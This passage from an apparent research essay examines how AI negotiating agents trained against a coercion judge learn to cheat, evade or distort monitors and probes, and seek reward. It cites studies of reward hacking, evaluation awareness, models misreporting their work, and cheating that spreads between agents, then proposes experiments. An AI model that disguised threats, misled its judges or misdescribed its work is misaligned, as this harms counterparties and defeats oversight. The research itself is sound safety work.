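Wong and colleagues also varied the strength of the penalty. They set its weight at half, one or two times the reward for a correct answer, and they changed the judge's threshold so that it flagged more or fewer answers. Then they compared the average penalty with the rest of the reward during the first 20 updates, before cheating began.

Runs were less likely to end in cheating or break down when the penalty made up more of the reward (correlation −0.65). Light penalties and judges that flagged little did not stop the cheating; the models cheated openly and were occasionally penalised. A developer who sees many flagged threats late in training may have set the penalty weight too low.

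But stronger penalties brought a greater risk of concealment. Training distorted the probe's readings of the model more when the penalty made up more of the reward, though this correlation was much weaker, at −0.24 (negative because lower scores mean more distortion). At the highest penalty weight, with a penalty proportional to the probe's score, the model gave only wrong answers in 40% of runs.

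The proportional penalty seems particularly risky. It would subtract 100 times the judge's estimated probability of a threat from the seller's reward, instead of 100 for each flag. The penalty would be 40 for a remark rated 0.4 and 30 for one rated 0.3, although neither would be flagged at a threshold of 0.5. Every small reduction in the judge's estimate raises the reward, so training can gradually improve the seller's disguise. With a yes-or-no flag, a change in wording doesn't affect the reward unless it moves the estimate across the threshold.

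Wong and colleagues also tried screening, discarding flagged answers as Williams and colleagues had done. Screening with the probe completely prevented the distortion, though models still cheated in ways the probe had missed from the start. Screening with the language-model judge brought no benefit. These results fit the difference between a filter and a penalty, since discarding an answer does not train the model to cheat differently, but training on the remaining answers can still make it cheat more.

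### Making honest work easier

Even without a judge, models cheated more often on harder tasks. On the hard set of coding problems, which the untrained model solved about 20% of the time, every unmonitored run ended in cheating. On an easier set, which it solved 49% of the time, 60% of unmonitored runs did. Models that cheated on the easy set started about 70 updates later than those on the hard set. Wong and colleagues doubled the length of the easy runs to find out whether cheating was only delayed, and the cheating rates hardly changed.

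A developer could apply this by giving the seller more negotiations in which an honest deal is achievable, and fewer in which honest offers nearly always fail. The effect would probably be smaller than in coding, because a threat can earn the seller more than an honest deal even when honest deals are easy to reach.

The biography environment resembles negotiation more closely, because inventing facts there scores higher than honest writing. A simple penalty did nothing to stop invention, whether the judge was a probe or a language model. When the researchers used a more capable language model as the judge and lowered its threshold, invention fell by 86 points and the problem disappeared. With the probe as judge, the same kind of redesign reduced invention by only 9 points. The probe had caught 68% of the invented facts in its training data but only about 30% of those that appeared during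 the run.

In the medical environment, both improved judges reduced agreement with wrong diagnoses to the level of models trained without the faulty reward. The language-model judge did not lower accuracy, while the probe lowered it by about one point.

These results are the strongest support for the view that a good enough judge works, and they came from the same model and training method as the failures. But the researchers had labels for the bad behaviour, so they could try several designs and see which one worked. A developer whose only measure of coercion is the judge could not compare designs this way.

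### Judges trained on earlier runs

A judge's accuracy before training was a poor guide to how well it worked during training. Wong and colleagues tested four large language models as judges, and all of them did about equally well on a fixed set of answers, but they diverged during training. Models trained against GLM 5.1, one of the more capable judges, solved 19.4% of problems, compared with 12.7% for those trained against Qwen3 235B. Letting the judge reason before its verdict helped Qwen but made GLM worse.

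The researchers had more success when they trained a new probe on answers from three runs in which the model had cheated freely, then used it as a penalty in fresh runs. When they repeated those three runs with the training data in the same order, none ended in cheating and the probe's readings stayed accurate. In seven runs with the data in a new order, the probe still suppressed cheating well, but the models learned something that distorted its readings by 0.32 (95% interval 0.27 to 0.36), about as much as with the original probe.

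The probe experiment is closer to the method that worked best for Wolf and colleagues, who restarted the policy from the original model each round, than to retraining a judge partway through a run. A judge retrained mid-run would also have to cope with an agent that has already adapted. For negotiators, a developer would first train some sellers on profit alone in a simulator and let them make threats. The developer would then label those threats, train a judge on them, and train the real seller from scratch against that judge. The same probe's distortion in new runs suggests that developers should keep reviewing the penalty even when the first results look good.

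### Several judges at once

A panel of judges should be harder to evade than one judge, provided that they miss different things. Suppose the panel flags a dialogue whenever any of its three judges does. If each judge independently misses 10% of threats, the panel misses only 0.1%. If they all miss the same threats, the panel misses 10%, as one judge would. If each judge also wrongly flags 2% of honest dialogues, independently of the others, the panel wrongly flags about 6%.

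The evidence from reward models is mixed. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), Coste and colleagues used a set-up like that of Gao and colleagues but optimized the policy against a cautious combination of several reward models' scores, such as the lowest score. This nearly eliminated overoptimization in best-of-n sampling, and also in reinforcement learning with a small KL penalty. In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein and colleagues also found that ensembles help, especially when their members are pretrained separately, but some flaws survived because all the members made similar errors.

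The judges in the coding environment had such shared errors. In three runs, the accuracy of the Qwen judge used in the reward fell by 43%. The accuracy of three other language models, which played no part in those runs, fell by 34%, 33% and 30% on the same answers. The policy had apparently learned to mislead judges in general, as in Zhou's experiment with a unanimous panel.

Wong and colleagues caution that stronger judges or different instructions might have done better, and all four judges used the same prompt. To be useful for detecting threats, a panel would need judges that rely on different information. Three language models reading the same transcript would probably all miss a threat that depends on a shipment the transcript doesn't mention, but a judge with access to the seller's delivery records might catch it.

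### Whether the newest models cheat less

The latest commercial models still differ widely in how often they cheat, which suggests that training has not solved the problem in general. In December 2026 news outlets reported low cheating rates for OpenAI and Anthropic models. The figures come from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public collection of safety tests by a company that also sells private evaluations to AI developers. For each of 20 models, it gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, while Gemini 4 Hydrogen, released the same month, cheated in 18.6%.

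Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1% of runs and the older Claude Opus 5 in 14.1%, while Gemini 3.8 Flash came last in the ranking with 62.8%. The estimates are quite uncertain (the interval for Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%), but not enough to explain differences this large, so some new models do cheat much less on these tasks than others. The ranking compares finished models, so we can't tell from it why they differ or separate the effects of penalties, better training tasks and character training.

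A low score can also depend on whether the model realizes it is being tested. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a quick experiment, which its author calls very tentative, in which one added line told the model that its task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. With that line, Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's barely changed, going from 57% to 53%. On the author's own benchmark, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time and Opus 5.5 about 30%, although the two had tied at 4.1% in Gray Swan's tests. The author at first took some of Fable's flagged runs for false alarms, then looked more closely and found that the model had misdescribed its own solutions.

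Other tests were less favourable. The UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked. Anthropic's internal audit of Claude Mythos 5.2 found that awareness of being tested had shaped the model's choices in 43% of transcripts, but *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) notes that the company gave little estimate of how this changed the model's behaviour.

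An agent that behaves well alone may also misbehave after seeing another agent do so. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with six leading models and about 20,000 agents. Agents that rarely cheated when working alone did so 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% of agents still cheated. Similarly, if a company's negotiating agents share records of past deals, an agent could copy a threat left in those records even if it had been flagged.

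## How to measure coercion without relying on the judge

When the judge flags the seller less often during training, a developer needs another measure of coercion to tell whether the seller has stopped coercing or learned to evade the judge. For this purpose, the experiments on reward models used a larger reward model, those on mathematics used a program that checked the answers, and those on lying used a background text that contradicted the lie. Coercion is harder to check than arithmetic, and nobody seems to have a comparably reliable measure of it.

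A program can detect that 5 + 8 + 28 = 31 is wrong from the line alone, but a transcript may not show the baseline to compare a proposal with, as with the debt collector's warning about the credit bureau. Even people who agree on all the facts can disagree about which baseline to use.

In Smith and colleagues' study of coercion, the most common technique was "demonstrative punishment", which appeared in 65% of coercion transcripts. Explicit conditional threats appeared in 54%. A judge that looks for stated conditions could miss many of the punishments. It is also hard to tell from the transcripts which threats worked. Targets approved 943 requests after a threat, but 99.7% of those approvals came either in the target's first reply or after the other agent had also argued its case. Some of these targets might have agreed without the threat.

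### Where Nozick and Wertheimer disagree

The philosopher Robert Nozick introduced the idea of a baseline in 1969. Kiener's encyclopedia entry *Coercion* explains that Nozick distinguished a statistical baseline, what one would normally expect to happen, from a moral baseline, what morality requires. The two usually agree. For example, a robber who demands "your money or your life" proposes to leave the victim worse off by either baseline.

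The normal and moral baselines give different answers in Nozick's example of a slave owner who beats a slave every morning and promises to skip tomorrow's beating in exchange for some task. The proposal is an offer compared with what normally happens, but a threat compared with what morality requires. Nozick resolved such conflicts by using whichever baseline the target prefers, so he counted the proposal as a threat. Alan Wertheimer, who used a moral baseline in 1987, would presumably have agreed.

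A proposal can be a threat when compared with the normal course of events but not when compared with what morality requires. For example, a drug supplier who normally sells an addict a dose for $20 says that today he will do so only if the addict also performs a disagreeable task. *Power conferring legal rules as coercive offers?* recounts that Nozick considered this a threat, even if morality requires the supplier not to sell drugs, because the addict prefers the normal course of events and that preference sets the baseline. On a moral baseline, the proposal is not a threat, because the addict has no right to the drugs.

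Suppose a seller has always sent the buyer's shipments overnight, although the contract allows a week. It now says it will take the full week unless it gets 70 of the 80, and the slower delivery would cost the buyer 50. Labellers who follow Nozick mark this as a threat. A judge trained on their labels flags it, and the penalty leaves the seller with −30, which is less than it would get from an even split. Labellers who use a moral baseline don't mark the proposal as a threat, so the seller keeps its 70 under a judge trained on their labels.

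If the reward covered a long relationship, a seller trained with the moral baseline could profit by granting favours until the buyer depended on them and then charging for them. With Nozick's rule, the seller would risk a penalty whenever it withdrew a favour, so it might learn not to grant any. A judge whose baseline was only what usually happens would be worse than either, because a seller that always delivered late could demand 70 for delivering on time and the judge would classify this as an offer.

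Kiener explains that, in Wertheimer's theory, a target is coerced only if it is also morally entitled to give in. Someone who kills a person because of a threat to their flowers therefore doesn't count as coerced. According to *Notes to Coercion*, Wertheimer thought several baselines useful, depending on what is at issue. A developer would have to choose one before labelling begins, since a judge trained on labels from several baselines would learn no consistent rule.

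### A payoff test for simulated games

In a simulated game, a developer can rerun events and compute what would have happened. A move then counts as coercive if refusing it leaves the target worse off than no contact:

harm from refusal = payoff with no contact − payoff after refusing

The test takes four steps:

1. Save the state of the game just before the buyer answers.
2. Make the buyer refuse, let the seller continue as its policy dictates, and record the buyer's payoff, including the effect of any delay.
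3. Run the same game with no contact between the two, and record the buyer's payoff again.
4. Repeat both runs many times, because the policies are partly random, and compare the averages.

Suppose the buyer in the shipment example refuses the seller's demand for 70. If the shipment still arrives on time, the harm is 0 and the demand was hard bargaining. If it arrives late, the harm is 50 and the demand was coercive. The proposed split is 70 to 10 in both cases, so we can't tell from the split alone whether the demand was coercive. Even an equal split can result from coercion, if the seller uses the risk of a late shipment to get 40 from a buyer that would otherwise have held out for 60 of the 80.

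The philosopher Harry Frankfurt proposed a very similar comparison, which *Coercion* (2026), a handout for an ethics course, calls the "subtraction baseline". It compares a proposal with what would have happened if the proposer had never intervened. This avoids treating ordinary price rises as threats. A merchant who raises prices leaves customers worse off than they normally are, but has only made them a poorer offer.

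The test can miss a punishment when the buyer also gains from trade. Suppose the delay costs the buyer 30 instead of 50, and the seller agrees to an even split, worth 40 to the buyer, after the buyer refuses its first demand. The buyer ends up with 40 − 30 = 10, which is better than no contact, even though the seller punished it for refusing. The developer should therefore apply the test to the shipment alone, excluding gains from the trade, so that the measured harm is 30.

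### Where the payoff test fails

The test takes no account of prior duties. If the seller was going to deliver late anyway and asks for 70 to deliver on time, refusing leaves the buyer no worse off than no contact, so the test misses the demand even if the contract promises on-time delivery. The test also flags demands that many people would consider legitimate, such as one from a creditor who will sue over an unpaid bill only if the debtor ignores a demand for payment. Some philosophers would still call that demand coercive. On the non-moralized accounts that Kiener describes, a police officer who orders someone to drop a gun or be shot is coercing that person, just as a robber is. A developer who wants agents to collect debts would have to list which consequences the agents may mention.

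The payoff test also doesn't account for dependence. In Frankfurt's view, withholding a benefit can be a threat if the target badly needs it, can't readily get it elsewhere and faces an unfair price. A seller of scarce medicine that demands 79 of the 80 still passes the test, because a buyer that refuses is no worse off than before.

The test can wrongly flag competition as coercion. *TradeWar* (Kong, Yang and Hou, 2026) simulates six countries negotiating tariffs and shares of each other's imports, with software computing the economic results. When an importer grants one supplier a 30% share, the others shrink in proportion, so two suppliers that each had half the market fall to 35% each. Suppose an importer turns to a new supplier only because an existing one has refused its terms. The existing supplier is worse off than it would have been with no contact, but most people would call this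 competition.

When agents deal repeatedly, the developer has to decide how much of their contact to remove from the comparison case. A buyer that gets ten even splits and suffers one punitive delay ends up with 400 − 50 = 350, far more than if it had never met the seller, so removing all contact hides the delay. Removing only the current negotiation avoids this problem, but the test can then miss a punishment that comes during the next one, as in implicit extortion. A reasonable compromise is to branch at each refusal, continue the game through several more deals and count only the shipments.

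Uncertainty about the seller's intentions is the most serious problem for a training experiment. Repeated runs can distinguish an unreliable warehouse from a seller that punishes refusals, because the warehouse causes delays whatever the buyer decides, but they don't solve the problem of bluffs. A seller rewarded for one negotiation at a time has no reason to carry out a threat, since it loses 5 by delaying the shipment. It may learn to threaten and then deliver on time. The buyer would lose nothing by refusing, so the payoff test would find no coercion, but buyers that don't know the threat is a bluff would keep paying.

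Changing the buyer's information can reveal these bluffs. The developer returns to the point where the buyer decided, adds a line to the buyer's private instructions saying that an outside carrier guarantees the shipment, and has the buyer answer again. A buyer that agreed out of fear of a delay will usually refuse, while one that gave in to hard bargaining should answer much as before. With 16 replies under each set of instructions, a fall in acceptance from 80% to 20% would exceed four standard errors. The check doesn't require anyone to recognize the threat from its wording. But a buyer may fear a delay that the seller never hinted at, so the developer should also run the check on sellers known to bargain honestly.

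Both tests measure only the target's situation. *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer* uses the term "coercee-focused" for accounts of this kind, which have dominated the philosophical literature since Nozick. The tests provide no evidence about why a seller does or does not coerce.

### Avoiding coercion or avoiding the judge

The seller's reasons matter because they affect what it will do when it thinks nobody is checking. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, gives the example of a model that could cheat on a programming task but decides against it because a grader would probably notice. The model behaves as intended, but it is reward-seeking, meaning it works out what will earn reward and does that.

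Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, explain how their experiments on o3 detect such models. One copy of the model learns from invented documents that the grader rewards a certain behaviour and that another party, such as users or OpenAI's leadership, wants the opposite. The other copy learns the reverse. The measure is

grader gap = rate of the behaviour if the grader favours it and the other party opposes it − rate if the grader opposes it and the other party favours it

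The two parties' preferences must conflict, because a model that learns only that graders like a certain coding style may adopt it on the assumption that users like it too. In an early test without this conflict, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law favored a certain style, concluded that the leadership must support the law, and adopted the style. The researchers conveyed the preferences through documents because models tend to suspect a test when they find a grader's preference in their instructions. One model chose what users wanted because it reasoned that graders would reward that choice.

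The first experiments were about programming style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. Over the o3 training run, the gap in the grader's favour tended to grow, while the gaps between other parties changed less. The broken-promise test and a test on falsifying regulatory reports showed the same trend.

To check the method, Højmark and colleagues applied it to models whose aims they knew. On short programming tasks, it correctly identified whether a model had been trained to please users, graders or OpenAI's leadership. Training another model to cheat raised its average grader gap from 33 to 86 percentage points. In tests of reward-seeking, two versions of o3 reasoned openly about graders in 30% to 32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at the grader in 39% to 42%, so reading their reasoning would have missed some of this behaviour.

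Reinforcement learning may not always have this effect. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate the result with Olmo 3, an open model with public versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. This was a course project on a single family of models, but it is a reason not to assume that every trained negotiator will pay attention to its judge.

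To apply the method to the seller, a developer would teach one copy that the judge rewards closing deals by any means while the company forbids threats. The other copy would learn that the judge penalizes threats while the company wants profit by any means. The developer would then count coercive dialogues with the payoff test and the guaranteed shipment, without using the judge. Invented figures show what four kinds of seller might do:

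| Seller | Coercion if the judge rewards deals and the company forbids threats | Coercion if the judge penalizes threats and the company wants profit | Grader gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects to coercion | 2% | 2% | 0 |
| Tries to satisfy the judge | 80% | 5% | +75 |
| Tries to satisfy the company | 5% | 80% | −75 |
| Makes veiled threats out of habit | 60% | 60% | 0 |

The grader gap alone can't distinguish a seller that objects to coercion from one that threatens out of habit. Training may have taught the habitual seller a wording that the judge misses without teaching it anything about judges. Its behaviour then doesn't depend on its beliefs about judges, so only the count of coercive dialogues reveals the problem.

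Researchers could test for evasion more directly by telling both copies that the company forbids coercion, but telling one that the judge reads only messages and the other that it also checks delivery records. A seller that avoids coercion itself would behave the same way in both cases, while one that only avoids detection might coerce through late deliveries when told that the judge reads only messages, and stop when told that it also checks delivery records.

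Højmark and colleagues caution that their results apply only to the kinds of task they tested, mostly programming. The documents can also affect behaviour by themselves. Both sets made the early version of o3 break far fewer promises, probably because they discussed honesty so much. Documents about threats might make both copies of a seller more careful, and if coercion became very rare in both, the gap between them would be hard to measure.

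### Why varied training may favour reward-seeking

Training the seller on many kinds of negotiation may make it more attentive to the judge. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, introduces a mathematical framework for the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The paper predicts that, with a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as reward-seeking.

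For example, suppose a seller practises in 30,000 negotiations. If they all involve shipments, the seller has 30,000 chances to improve a trick that works only with shipments. If the developer divides them equally among 100 kinds of negotiation, the seller has only 300 chances to improve a trick that works in only one kind. But a habit of working out what the judge will flag can still help in all 30,000.

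The earlier essay *Physics of RL* explores the idea with a toy model in which an agent either reasons about reward or relies on task-specific skills. The agent gets better at whichever approach it uses, and some of the improvement carries over to similar tasks. As the number of environments grows, reward-seeking takes over if it gives better results on average and carries over at least as well as task-specific skills. This takes more environments when reward-seeking starts out rarer.

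The toy model assumes that getting better at a task without thinking about reward doesn't help an agent that thinks about reward. The author considers this unrealistic, but expects that a more realistic version would make reward-seeking easier to learn. A commenter points out that the model leaves out the training needed to learn to reason about reward. If that reasoning depends on task-specific skills, improving those skills may be more useful.

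Reasoning about the judge could spread even if it earns no reward. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) used GRPO to train a very simple policy, with rewards that depended only on the quality of each action. A trait still spread if it was more common in high-quality actions. Training could not spread a trait that no action displayed. If the sellers' most skilful dialogues also contain reasoning about the judge, training could make that reasoning more common.

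A seller that practises many kinds of negotiation is therefore less likely to perfect one remark about the port, but it may become better at working out what any judge will notice.

### An experiment to compare the three positions

The shipment example could serve as the game. After each negotiation, the seller decides whether to deliver on time. The buyer's private instructions mention the shipment, but the judge reads only the messages. The buyer is a fixed language model that gives in to more than 60% of threats, because at a lower rate threats could lose the seller money even without a judge. In half of the negotiations, an outside carrier controls the shipment, which shows how well the seller bargains when it can't delay delivery.

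The experiment would compare five rewards:

- **No judge:** the seller receives only its payoff.
- **Fixed judge:** each flag costs the seller 100. Before training, the judge catches 90% of coercive dialogues and wrongly flags 2% of the others.
- **Retrained judge:** after each of four rounds, the developer labels a sample of new dialogues with the two tests, adds them to the old labels, trains a new judge and restarts the seller from the original model.
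- **Random-error judge:** software starts from the tests' verdict and changes it at random, so that its detection and false alarm rates match the fixed judge's initial rates.
- **Gold reward:** the seller loses 100 whenever either test finds coercion.

Ten runs for each reward, with the training data in different orders, would show how much the results vary by chance. In every run, the developer would track both the judge's flags and the rate of coercion measured by the tests. Checking all 31,000 dialogues in a run, with 16 replies under each set of instructions, would take about a million short replies.

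The tests would also reveal how often the untrained seller makes each kind of threat, including threats that the judge misses. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives an equation that could help to decide how long training should last. If a share π of dialogues contains some behaviour, and its rewards are g standard deviations above those of the alternatives, the log-odds of the behaviour rise at a rate of roughly

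constant × g × π(1 − π)

The developer can estimate the constant from a single run. With equal values of g, a threat in 1% of dialogues gains about ten times as fast as one in 0.1%. The equation also implies that, while a behaviour is rare, halving its starting share doubles the time it needs to spread, much as in the mathematics experiments on exposure. A short run could therefore make almost any judge look safe. If threats are too rare to spread in a run of practical length, the developer could introduce some by fine-tuning the seller before the run.

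The three positions make different predictions:

| Reward | Agents will learn threats the judge misses | A good enough judge works | The judge should stay out of the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No judge | Coercion spreads | Coercion spreads | Coercion spreads, and the flags still measure it |
| Fixed judge | Coercion falls, then returns while flags stay near 2% | Coercion and flags both stay low | Low flags no longer show whether coercion is low |
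| Retrained judge | Each new seller finds another gap | Coercion falls from round to round | Only a measure kept out of training can confirm progress |
| Random-error judge | Coercion stays low | Coercion stays low | Coercion stays low in training, but the motive remains |
| Gold reward | Coercion stays low | Coercion stays low | Coercion stays low in training, but the motive remains |

The most useful comparison is between the fixed judge and the random-error judge, because they start with the same error rates but only the fixed judge's errors follow a pattern. If coercion returns only with the fixed judge, the seller has probably exploited that pattern. If it returns with both, something else is wrong, perhaps the penalty or the training method. If it returns with neither, there is more reason to think the judge is good enough, provided that the runs were long enough and the seller made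 some threats the judge missed before training began.

If the judge caught a smaller share of threats as training went on in the no-judge runs, that would count against the third position. Testing that position's remedy would require another group of sellers that practise against buyers who refuse most threats.

The developer could then repeat the fixed-judge runs with 100 kinds of negotiation and the same total number of dialogues. If Apollo Research's prediction applies to negotiators, these sellers should have a larger grader gap than those that practised only with shipments. The simulation by Kong and colleagues could be a more demanding version of the game. Its countries can raise import barriers without anyone's consent, so they can make real threats. A developer can also use its fixed random seeds to compare what happens after a refusal with what happens without any contact, under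 the same economic shocks.
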